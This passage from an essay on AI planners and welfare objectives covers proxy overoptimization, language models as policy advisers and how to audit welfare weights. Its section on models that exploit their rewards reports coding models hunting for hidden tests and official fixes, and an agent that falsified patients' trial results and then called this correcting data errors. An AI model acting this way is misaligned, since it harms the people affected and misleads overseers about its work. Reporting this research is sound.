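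|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The planner can first use the spare resources, which makes nobody worse off. It then has to take resources from health and free time. This still raises welfare at first, because the resources that produce one unit of health could produce more than one unit of output. Past the best balance, taking more lowers welfare, but the planner's score keeps rising, so it continues until welfare is lower than at the start.

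Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the planner settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. They also prove that welfare eventually falls below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This result assumes, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. A more capable optimizer would have the same problem, because the state with the highest score is itself bad.

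Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the missing attributes may not be able to fall that far. If the economy in the table started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, welfare would rise from 12 to 14.1 even though health and free time fell to zero. Neth adds that the theorem excludes any view of welfare that limits how bad things can get, although a partial objective can do harm on those views too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, that today's economy is better than every possible economy in which health is at its minimum. If this holds, fully maximizing an objective that omits health must leave people worse off than they are today. Many people would accept the condition for health. But the argument only covers where optimization ends, so a government cannot use it to predict how soon the harm would begin.

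### Language models that exploit their rewards

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published their model, AI systems were mostly too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made this point about the language models it studied and warned that this could change.

Developers reward programming models for code that passes automatic tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models new problems in a setting that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems, by searching the project's history for the official fix and the file system for hidden tests. Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answers.

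Training can make a model exploit gaps in its measure more often. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run, before the researchers removed leaked solutions, in which the model exploited those solutions in 12 percent of all attempts in one environment but in 43 percent of rewarded attempts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports an exploit rate of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version that had further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive evidence about one family of models.

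Some language models also break rules in simulated administrative work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 invented workplaces. The share of runs in which a model deliberately broke the rules ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most models.

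In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 patients had a test result at or below the cut-off of 10, and another 25 had a result of 10.5. An agent running on MiniMax M2.7 replaced those 25 results with invented lower ones and described this as correcting data errors. The scenarios are stress tests, so the rates do not measure how often an agent in a real ministry would falsify data, but they still show why a planner should not be able to edit the statistics that determine its score.

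### The cheapest way to raise each score

A designer can look for weaknesses in advance by asking how a planner could most easily improve each score without making people better off.

An optimizer can raise mean income by changing who is counted. If the poorest of the five households moved abroad or dropped out of the survey, the mean would rise from $40,000 to $47,500 although nobody earned more. Schools have improved their test results this way. Lorenzo García, a superintendent in El Paso, Texas, went to prison after a scheme that kept weak students out of the grade that took the tests. A planner that follows the same people before and after a policy, wherever they live, cannot raise the mean this way.

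The median gives no weight to the poorest household, so a planner can raise it by moving money from the bottom to the middle. The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that democracies tend to do something similar, because middle-income voters can use the state to tax both rich and poor for their own benefit. His theory was about voting, though, and no government is known to have raised its median this way to meet a target.

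A poverty rate rewards lifting the households just below the line. Suppose five of a country's 20 households are below a poverty line of $15,000, and the government has $7,000 to spend. The table gives their incomes in thousands of dollars. The last column adds up the squares of each household's distance below the line, a method James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed in 1984.

| | Incomes of the five | Poverty rate | Sum of squared shortfalls |
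|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 25% | 170 |
| $7,000 to those nearest the line | 5, 8, 15, 15, 15 | 10% | 149 |
| $7,000 to the poorest | 12, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 25% | 79 |
| Nothing spent, $7,000 taken from the two poorest | 1, 5, 15, 15, 15 | 10% | 296 |

Taking money from the two poorest households lowers the poverty rate as much as spending $7,000 does, while giving everything to the poorest doesn't lower it at all. Measuring poverty by squared shortfalls reverses this ranking.

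Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that when Chicago schools had to raise the number of pupils above a pass mark, scores improved in the middle of the range but not among the weakest pupils. A relative poverty line has a further weakness. It is set as a share of median income, so it falls when the median falls. In 2010–11 the relative poverty rate of British children dropped largely because median income fell.

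A planner can lower the Gini coefficient just by making the rich poorer. Destroying $60,000 of the richest household's income would cut the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.23, while Policy C, which raises the three lowest incomes, cuts it only to 0.33. The historian Walter Scheidel has argued that the largest falls in inequality in history came from wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states.

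Life satisfaction is measured by survey answers, so a planner could raise the score by influencing the answers without improving people's lives. Angus Deaton found that asking Americans about politics first lowered their ratings of their own lives by almost as much as losing a job does. Suppose changing the question order raised the average rating by 0.1 points among 50 million adults for a year. At the CEP's value of £15,920 per WELLBY, the planner would record a benefit of about £80 billion. People with a stake in a survey have tried to influence it before. In 2008, a recording caught staff at Kingston University in London urging students to give inflated answers in a national satisfaction survey because a low ranking would devalue their degrees.

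### What the remedies cost

A minimum level for health or income limits how much of either a planner can sacrifice. In the four-attribute example, floors of 4 for both health and free time would raise welfare at the planner's highest score from 14.1 to 19.7. The floors do not have to be exactly right, but someone has to think of each attribute and measure it. A limit can also become a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports the claim that airlines began scheduling crews close to the legal maximum of duty hours once regulators set one.

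Using several measures at once makes exploitation harder, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. Taking money from the poorest raises the median but also increases the squared shortfalls. As with a dashboard, someone must decide how to weigh the measures. Measures can also share a weakness. Manheim's example is that testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test. Likewise, the mean, the median, the poverty rate and the Gini coefficient would all be wrong if a planner altered the income register.

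Limiting how far a planner may move from current practice also works, but it can block large improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized planners for departing from ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulation, the best version achieved about 84 percent of the improvement available to a planner trained on the true goal, but in a pandemic simulation it achieved only about 21 percent. The pandemic objective omitted the political cost of lockdowns, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a planner without limits kept restrictions high even when infections were low.

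The limit's effect also depends on what it applies to. In the pandemic simulation, requiring the planner's actions to stay close to normal achieved almost nothing, but limiting how far the resulting situations could differ from normal worked better. Small changes can add up, so a yearly cap on tax changes might not prevent a large shift in who is poor.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume instead that the true goal could be anything that has a given correlation with the proxy under current practice. Their planner maximizes the result for the worst of these possible goals. In five test environments, it had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One version also shows which features of the world the policy is most likely to neglect, which could help officials decide what to measure next. But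 officials would have to choose the correlation without observing the true goal. If they set it too high, the planner will rely too much on a poor proxy, and if they set it too low, it will hardly change current policy.

Officials can also withhold some indicators from the planner, such as food bank visits or hospital admissions, and use them only to check its proposals. A policy that raises the score while these get worse deserves suspicion. Manheim notes that people work out a secret measure from what earns rewards, and a planner could do the same if officials retrain it after every failed check, so this protection weakens over time. Secrecy also prevents citizens from challenging the criteria. Publishing the indicators after each decision and then replacing them would reduce both problems, though the supply of good indicators is limited. Leaving the checks to outside auditors would also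 help with both.

Officials can revise the objective regularly, since an objective may be right only for a while. In the four-attribute example, output and jobs were the right things to increase until the economy reached the best balance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the economy reaches the best possible state if officials keep updating the objective to shift resources from their least valuable use to their most valuable, with everything else held fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on welfare, and that officials who could do that would not need a proxy.

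Neth suggests a more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge. Cuts to early education may take a decade to affect earnings, and a recession can make a good policy look harmful. Frequent revisions also make taxes harder for households and businesses to predict.

### Stated and unstated objectives

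Even if a government gave an AI system no explicit objective because every remedy has drawbacks, the system would still favour some outcomes over others. Rosenfeld and Xu show that even training a model only to make accurate predictions treats every correct prediction as equally valuable, whoever it concerns. A language model that has to build whatever society it considers best, as in *TaxAgent*, also makes trade-offs, but nobody can read them from a formula.

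An explicit objective can be tested before anyone uses it. Manheim recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. In the poverty example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show that the planner would take money from the poorest, and to suggest a better measure.

Stating an objective precisely does not make it safe to maximize without limit. A ministry with a vague goal may do less harm than a planner that maximizes a precise but incomplete formula. The case for stating the objective is therefore strongest when the planner uses it to find promising policies near current practice, and officials check those policies against other evidence before adopting any.

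## The distributive judgements of language models used as policy advisers

If a language model has no stated objective, researchers have to infer its values from its answers. If the model recommends policy C over policy A for the five households, it makes the same choice as a planner with an inequality aversion (ε) above about 0.75. But it might choose C for another reason, such as a prediction about how the richest household would react, so a single answer is weak evidence of its values. Researchers therefore give the model many related choices and look for a pattern in its answers.

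The results so far look contradictory. Language models favour efficiency in one experiment, penalize inequality heavily in another, and divide national budgets very differently from European governments in a third.

### Dividing work among twelve recipients

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models play the mayor of a small town. The mayor hands out tasks, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks are maths problems and factual questions. Recipients earn a commission for each task they receive, whether or not they solve it, so the researchers treat the number of tasks as a recipient's welfare. The score is

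score = (1 − Gini) × return

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor distributes the tasks, and the return is the number of solved tasks divided by the computing cost. Each of the 63 test cases has 50 tasks that mostly suit the same few recipients. The mayor gets the highest return by relying on those recipients, which leaves the others without work.

The first factor, which the researchers call fairness, is easy to picture. If the mayor divides the tasks equally among three recipients and gives the other nine nothing, fairness is 3/12, or 0.25. The table compares some of the models with simple rules:

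| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the highest return | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 58.7 | 26.8 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

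Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" preference for productivity over equality. All 20 models distributed work less equally than random choice would. But the "utilitarian" label does not fit the researchers' measure of welfare. If every task adds the same amount to a recipient's welfare, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer capable recipients. Choosing recipients who fail would even raise total welfare, because the mayor can reassign a failed task and the second recipient also earns a commission.

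The score is also a weak guide to good judgement. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. A rule based only on the return beat all of them, even though Shi and colleagues multiplied return by fairness so that no mayor could do well by sacrificing either. This can happen because doubling the return makes up for halving fairness, and with 12 recipients fairness cannot fall below 1/12, even if one recipient gets all the work.

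A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. Grok-4 did worse on both fairness and return than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks, so no weighting of the two goals can justify its choices. Some models relied too much on the initial ability ratings. The correlation between these ratings and the number of tasks each recipient received was 0.80 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. A model that keeps favouring highly rated recipients despite their disappointing results may score low even if it gives equality as much weight as any other model does.

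The researchers could shift the allocations by changing the prompt. In ten models, promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence and principle had less than half as much effect on fairness. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose fairness rose from about 0.48 to 0.70 while its return fell by a quarter. The original prompt already asked for a fair and efficient allocation, without defining either word. The additions may have changed how the models interpreted that request more than they changed any underlying preference.

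Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to keep their reasoning short. With the shortest answers, the distribution of tasks became less equal for eight of the nine models tested, but the return rose for only five of the nine and fell for the other four. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS became much worse on both measures, which looks more like poor decision-making than a change of values.

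### Dividing a national budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt gave the size of the budget, described the country's main social problems, and listed 72 spending lines in 12 areas. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in all.

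On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3 percent of the Spanish budget and 14.1 percent of the German one, whereas European countries spend 40 to 45 percent. They gave housing about four times its usual share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán call this a systematic bias and attribute it to training data in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions.

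Some of the gap arises because the list of spending lines includes education, justice and the environment, which are missing from the reference figures for actual budgets. A model that funds them has less left for everything else. The table compares the five areas that appear in both, using approximate averages and the midpoints of the reference ranges. The last column shows what each area would get if a model divided the money equally among all 72 lines.

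| Area | Models | Actual budgets | Models, share of these five | Actual, share of these five | Equal division among 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 42% | 25% | 49% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 6% | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Housing | 9% | 2% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| Family | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Within these five areas, the models gave health and families about their usual share but still gave pensions only half of theirs. The excess for employment and housing looks larger than before.

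The number of lines the list gives each area may explain part of this. Only five of the 72 lines concern pensions and older people, so dividing the budget equally among the lines would give them 7 percent, and GPT-4o gave them about 8 percent. Housing has seven lines and would get 10 percent, slightly more than the models gave it. A list with one line for housing and ten for different kinds of pension might have produced quite different budgets. Equal division cannot explain Claude's budgets, though, which gave pensions 25.6 percent in Spain and 19.7 percent in Germany.

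The models clearly differed, although the published significance tests overstate the evidence. With 24 budgets per country, the test statistic cannot exceed 23, but the reported value for justice is 49.5. The researchers probably counted each spending line as a separate observation. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is obvious without a test, because Claude's six budgets all gave pensions between 24 and 26 percent. Other results were much less stable. DeepSeek gave Spanish health care between 7 and 24 percent, so two officials who asked the same question could have received very different advice.

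Whether departing from current budgets counts as bias depends on the reason. Of the $390 billion budget given for Spain in the prompt, pensions would get about $60 billion under the models' average, compared with at least $156 billion under the actual shares. A government that adopted the models' average would cut pensions by more than 60 percent, although it owes most of the money to people who have paid contributions for decades. If the models did not account for these commitments, they made a factual mistake that would matter on any plausible welfare measure.

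But someone who knows about the commitments could still want to move money from pensions to housing. Contributory pensions generally pay more to people who earned more, so trimming the largest ones to house homeless people could raise any score that gives extra weight to low incomes. Current budgets also reflect political power, including the votes of older people, so they are not a neutral standard of fairness. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest correcting the models by training them on real budgets or adjusting their answers towards actual shares. This would remove the factual mistakes but produce an adviser that recommends whatever governments already do. Telling the model what the country spends and owes, and then asking what it would change, would correct the mistakes while leaving room for a different judgement.

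### Rating policies by their forecast effects

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) asked language models to rate policies from 0 to 100. The prompt cast the model as a minister or central bank governor, named a type of policy, such as a tax reform or a fiscal stimulus, and gave forecasts for seven outcomes, so the model did not have to work out the policy's effects. Each forecast had two versions, which makes 128 combinations for each of five types of policy. GPT-4o mini rated every combination 100 times.

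| Outcome | Better forecast | Worse forecast | Change in rating with the worse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower | Higher | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall | Emissions and pollution rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini falls by 2 points | Gini rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial stability | System stays stable | Bank stress becomes more likely | −12.7 |
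| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 points above baseline | 0.5 points above baseline | −2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left, because inequality affects its ratings much more than growth does. But the size of each effect depends on the two forecasts being compared. The inequality forecasts differ by four Gini points, which is a lot for a two-year forecast, while the growth forecasts differ by only 1.5 points. Both growth forecasts are also good news, whereas one inequality forecast is good news and the other is bad.

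The difference between the effects is less dramatic when they are converted to equal steps. Each extra Gini point lowers the rating by about 3.6, and each extra point of growth raises it by about 2.0. In the five-household example, where the changes are much larger, policy A raises income by 25 percent and the Gini coefficient by 10 points. If the same rates held there, policy A would be rated about 14 points higher than doing nothing, policy B about 7 higher and policy C about 26 higher. The order would be C, A, B and doing nothing, the same as Atkinson's function gives at ε = 1. This extrapolates far beyond the range that Chupilkin tested, but it shows that a model can appear to ignore growth and still rank policies as a fairly conventional welfare function would.

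Chupilkin also had GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the fiscal stimulus. The worse inequality forecast lowered their ratings by 9 to 17 points. The effect of unemployment varied much more, from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether these models are to the left of voters, economists or actual finance ministers.

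### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because all three experiments tested GPT-4o, in slightly different versions. In the role of mayor, it distributed tasks about as unequally as if it had divided them evenly among six of the 12 recipients. In the role of finance minister, it rated a policy 16 points lower when inequality was higher.

These choices are compatible, since someone who gives the work to the most capable people may also oppose a tax reform that makes incomes less equal. The output-first argument is for a similar combination, producing as much as possible and then redistributing the gains. The simulated town has no taxes or benefits, so the mayor can equalize only the number of tasks. The return from the solved tasks goes to nobody in particular.

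The experiments also differ in how much the model has to work out. Chupilkin's prompts state the change in the Gini coefficient. The budget prompts list only the names of spending lines, so the model must infer who gains from each. A model could react strongly when a prompt says that a policy raises inequality, yet recommend a policy that raises it just as much when the prompt doesn't mention the effect. This matters to ministers because many proposals reach them without a distributional forecast.

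For these reasons, none of the experiments yields a value of ε that would predict a model's advice on a different task. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to later models.

### Google DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

An adviser's values are also hard to identify when one recommendation depends on many automated judgements. In the Google DeepMind paper that used a multi-agent system to compare 24 policies, Jacobs and Imas considered a range of futures, from mild disruption of the job market to an economy that hardly needs human labour. They chose a "least regret" strategy, one that should not turn out much worse than the alternatives in any of these futures. It combines a negative income tax with support for particular industries.

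Which of two policies is worse depends on the welfare measure. The paper's abstract names two aims, securing consumers' welfare and spreading the gains from technology, but doesn't weight them. In the companion essay, Jacobs and Imas assess agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience. A policy of generous payments that leaves people comfortable but powerless might score well on a measure based only on income.

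In the example of the five households, a recommendation of this kind depends heavily on the welfare measure. Suppose a negative income tax pays each household half of the amount by which its income falls short of $30,000, and the richest household pays for it. The incomes become $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $85,000. The mean and the median do not change, so a planner that maximizes either has no reason to adopt the policy, and would reject it if people worked even slightly less. The policy raises welfare under any function that meets the transfer principle, as long as the reduction in work is small enough.

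Support for the policy also depends on the forecast of job losses. If the middle household loses its job to AI and its income falls to $10,000, the median drops to $20,000. The same negative income tax would then raise the median to $25,000, so a planner that maximizes the median would also choose it. Support for the policy can therefore come from concern for the poor or from an expectation that job losses will reach the middle. A government that adopts the recommendation should know which one it is relying on.

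Having several agents evaluate the policies may not make the result more balanced. If they all run on the same language model, or on models trained on similar data, they may have the same leanings, and their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Influence on the people who decide

Governments usually expect officials to correct for an adviser's leanings before acting on the advice. Two experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024), which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán summarize, suggest that this protection is incomplete. Participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral language model. Before and after the conversation, they gave their opinions on political topics in one experiment and divided a budget among four areas of government in the other.

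Participants who talked to a partisan model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their original views, and they were largely unaware of its influence. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The models were deliberately made partisan for the experiment, so an ordinary chatbot with a weaker leaning might have less influence. Changes in opinion recorded straight after a conversation may also fade before an official has to make a real decision.

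The participants had committed to a budget before the conversation but still changed it. Asking officials to write down their own view first would probably not protect them either, but it would let a colleague see how far they had moved and ask them to justify the change. A popular model could also have a wider effect than one official with unusual views, because it could push thousands of officials in the same direction.

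### Simulated citizens

A language model can also influence policy by supplying data. To predict how a reform would affect life satisfaction, a ministry could have a model answer a survey on behalf of thousands of simulated citizens, which is much cheaper than surveying real ones. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested how well six recent models can do this, using data from 93,901 real survey respondents in 66 countries and territories. Each model received a respondent's characteristics, such as income, education and attitudes, and predicted that person's life satisfaction.

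All six models correctly predicted higher average satisfaction at higher incomes, but they exaggerated the difference by 10 to 31 percent. Their predicted answers also varied much too little within income groups. The standard deviation of real answers within these groups averaged 2.17 points, compared with 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These three models' figures were 24 to 60 percent too small.

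The models did better on the relative pattern, largely reproducing the finding that real answers vary most among people on low incomes. But when Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 profiles, Claude Sonnet 5's average prediction rose strongly with income, while the spread showed essentially no steady change. The pattern in the original predictions must therefore come mostly from other characteristics associated with income. A simulated pay rise may not show a ministry how a real one would affect the spread of life satisfaction.

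Some of the missing variation is to be expected, because even a good forecaster's predictions vary less than people's real answers. If people's characteristics explain a quarter of the variance in their life satisfaction, the best possible predictions from those characteristics would have only half the standard deviation of the real answers. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the predictions as a population's answers.

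That mistake matters most for welfare measures that respond to inequality. Many of them, including the one Jones and Klenow use to compare countries, subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the standard deviation. Using Claude Sonnet 5's predictions in such a measure would remove about 83 percent of the penalty for inequality within income groups.

The people missing from the simulation are often those a policy is meant to help. Suppose life satisfaction in an income group follows a bell curve around an average of 7. About 8 percent of people would be below 4 with the real spread, but only about 0.04 percent would be with Claude Sonnet 5's simulated spread. A mental health programme for very unhappy people would look almost useless in this simulation, because hardly anyone in it would need the programme.

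## How to audit the values in a policy objective

A ministry has two ways to find out whom an AI system favours. If the system has a written objective, the ministry can test how the score responds to simple changes in people's incomes. It can also look at the policies the system chooses and work out which values would explain them. The first method gives exact answers, but only about the written objective. The second works even for a language model with no written objective, but the auditor has to know, or assume, what each policy would do.

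### Tests for a written formula

Most welfare measures can be calculated in a spreadsheet, so an auditor can test one without understanding its mathematics. The table shows five measures' scores for five households as they are today, and then after one change at a time. Incomes are in thousands of dollars. The last measure adds up incomes but counts only the first $104,000 of each household's income.

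| Objective | Today | Richest gains 10 | Poorest gains 10 | 5 moves from richest to poorest | All incomes double | A household with 15 joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 80 | 35.8 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| Geometric mean (ε = 1) | 29.9 | 30.5 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| Equality times productivity | 100 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 200 | 108 |
| Total, ignoring income above 104 | 200 | 204 | 210 | 200 | 304 | 215 |

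If a score stays the same when someone gains, it gives that person no weight, and if it falls, the planner has a reason to harm them. Raising the richest household's income is enough to expose the Pareto failure in the AI Economist's formula. The transfer shows that three of the five objectives do not respond to inequality between the two ends of the distribution.

When all incomes double, the score should rise, and the auditor should also check whether the policies keep their order. The objective that ignores income above 104 ranks policy B first at today's incomes, but it ranks policy C first, by 322 to 316, if every income under every policy doubles. Inflation of 3 percent a year doubles prices in about 23 years, so a planner with this objective would eventually change its advice even if real incomes stayed the same. A designer who sets a threshold in dollars therefore has to adjust it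 for inflation.

Adding a household lowers the first three scores and raises the other two. A ministry should know whether its score would rise or fall before it lets a planner influence migration or housing, though neither result is simply a mistake.

The most informative test is to add one dollar to each household in turn. Dividing each change in the score by the change for the middle household gives the welfare weights:

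| Objective | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean (ε = 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Equality times productivity | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green Book formula (ε = 1.3) | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

An auditor can measure the weights even if nobody can read the code, because the test only requires running the code again with a slightly different income. The weights may change as incomes change, so the test is worth repeating on the outcomes the planner expects to produce.

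The auditor can test the individual welfare index in a similar way, by changing a household's health, working hours or size while keeping its income fixed and checking whether the score changes. Delaying a gain by ten years reveals the discount factor. At 0.95 a year, the delayed gain counts for 60 percent as much as an immediate one.

These tests cannot show whether a trained system pursues its objective. The planner that blocked on-ramps had learned to do what its formula rewarded, but training can also fail, and a language model may interpret a prompt differently than intended. The auditor therefore also needs to examine the system's choices.

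### What a single choice reveals

An auditor who assumes that a system uses one of Atkinson's functions can narrow down its inequality aversion (ε) from its choices. If the system picks policy A over policy C, ε must be below about 0.76. If it prefers C to A, but A to doing nothing, ε is between about 0.76 and 1.27.

If a system prefers B to A, no value of ε can explain its choice, because every Atkinson function ranks A higher. The system may be maximizing the median income, or responding to something that isn't in the table of incomes.

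An auditor can design questions that narrow the range faster. Suppose the system chooses between a small gain of d for one household and a larger gain of D for a household with r times the income. It is indifferent if

ε = log(D / d) / log(r)

A system that ranks $100 for a household on $20,000 above $200 for one on $40,000 has an ε above 1. If the auditor starts with a range from 0 to 4 and each answer halves it, seven answers narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

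Language models often answer the same question differently, so a real audit would need many more answers. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to learn a policymaker's values from such data. It considers power means, a family of functions that includes the equally distributed equivalent income. It proves that an algorithm can learn these functions from either the policymaker's scores for different outcomes or comparisons between pairs of outcomes, even if the judgements contain errors. The number of examples required grows at a manageable rate. But the proof assumes that the policymaker's values belong to this family, which would not be true of someone who prefers B to A.

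### What a tax schedule implies

Economists have applied the same reasoning to governments. In the inverse-optimum method, they assume that a government has chosen the best tax schedule by its own standards, then calculate what those standards must be.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, explains the logic with a tax cut of $1 for everyone who earns about y. Each of them gains $1. The cost to the government is

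g(y) = 1 + FE(y)

where FE(y), the fiscal externality, is the revenue the government loses because people change how much they earn. It is negative if the government gains revenue. If spending a dollar of revenue on one income group raised social welfare more than spending it on another, the government could improve its score by changing the tax schedule. At the best schedule this is impossible, so each group's welfare weight must be proportional to g(y), the cost of giving that group a dollar.

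For people who would work in any case, and whose working hours do not fall simply because they are richer, the formula becomes

g(y) = 1 − e × a × t / (1 − t)

As in the Saez formula, e measures how strongly earnings respond to taxes. The marginal tax rate is t, and a depends on the shape of the income distribution around y. The term a is positive at high incomes, where the tax cut leads more people to raise their earnings towards y than to reduce them, and negative at low incomes, where the opposite happens. If e is 0.3, a is 1.5 and t is 40 percent, then g is 0.70.

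Hendren estimated the weights from all US income tax returns for 2012. They fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top, and cross 1 at an income of around $43,000. By making taxes less progressive, the government could turn $1 from the poorest into about $1.77 for the richest. Making taxes more progressive would turn $1 from the richest into about 57 cents for the poorest, a 43 percent leak from Okun's bucket. Okun would have accepted a 60 percent leak, so he would probably have wanted more redistribution.

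If one household has ten times the income of another, a ratio of 1.77 between them implies an ε of only about 0.25. The income gap between the top and bottom of the American distribution is more than tenfold, so the implied ε is even lower. An AI planner that learned its values from the tax schedule would therefore choose policy A, although the US government briefly recommended an ε of 1.4 for analysing regulations.

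Hendren mainly uses the weights to measure what redistribution costs. Average household income in the United States rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. If the government had used taxes to spread this growth equally, about $15,000 per household would have been left, because people would have changed how much they earned. Used this way, the weights describe how taxpayers behave and need not reflect anyone's view of fairness.

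The moral reading requires the stronger assumptions that legislators chose the schedule deliberately and agreed with the auditor about how people respond to taxes. In the example with a 40 percent tax rate, the implied weight is 0.90 if e is 0.1 and 0.50 if e is 0.5. Two auditors studying the same tax law could therefore disagree about how much the government values a dollar to the rich only because they use different estimates of e.

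*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the method also assumes the government adds up weighted gains. The method would still produce weights for a government that cared only about the median, but those weights would poorly predict what that government did next.

### PROGRESA

Income taxes depend mostly on income and mostly change income, but a poverty programme may select families on many characteristics and also affect their health and schooling. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the method to such programmes and tests it on PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997.

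PROGRESA paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they took their children to the doctor and sent them to school. Officials ranked households within poor villages by a score based on characteristics such as family structure, occupation, housing and indigenous language. Indigenous households ranked high, which could mean that officials valued them more or that these households benefited more from the money.

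To separate these explanations, Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each kind of household gained. The government had chosen 320 of 506 villages at random to join in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. In the villages that joined early, consumption rose by about 16 percent and young children had 0.165 fewer sick days each, on average. School absences hardly changed. The gains varied widely, and consumption rose more in indigenous households.

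The researchers then described the value of enrolling a household with a formula:

value = w × (1 + b₁ × change in log consumption + b₂ × change in school days missed + b₃ × change in sick days)

The welfare weight w depends on the household's income, size and indigenous status, and on the age and education of its head. The 1 stands for the value of paying the household, regardless of the payment's effects. A computer searched for the values of w and b that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

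When two households have the same place in the queue but one would gain twice as much, the ranking makes sense only if each unit of gain counts twice as much for the other household. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) proves more generally, for algorithms that classify people, that the weights that justify an allocation are inversely proportional to what each person would gain from receiving a little more.

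The table compares each kind of household with an otherwise identical one, which has a value of 1. The 2003 column is for a revised score the government used when it expanded the programme. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| Household | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
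| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
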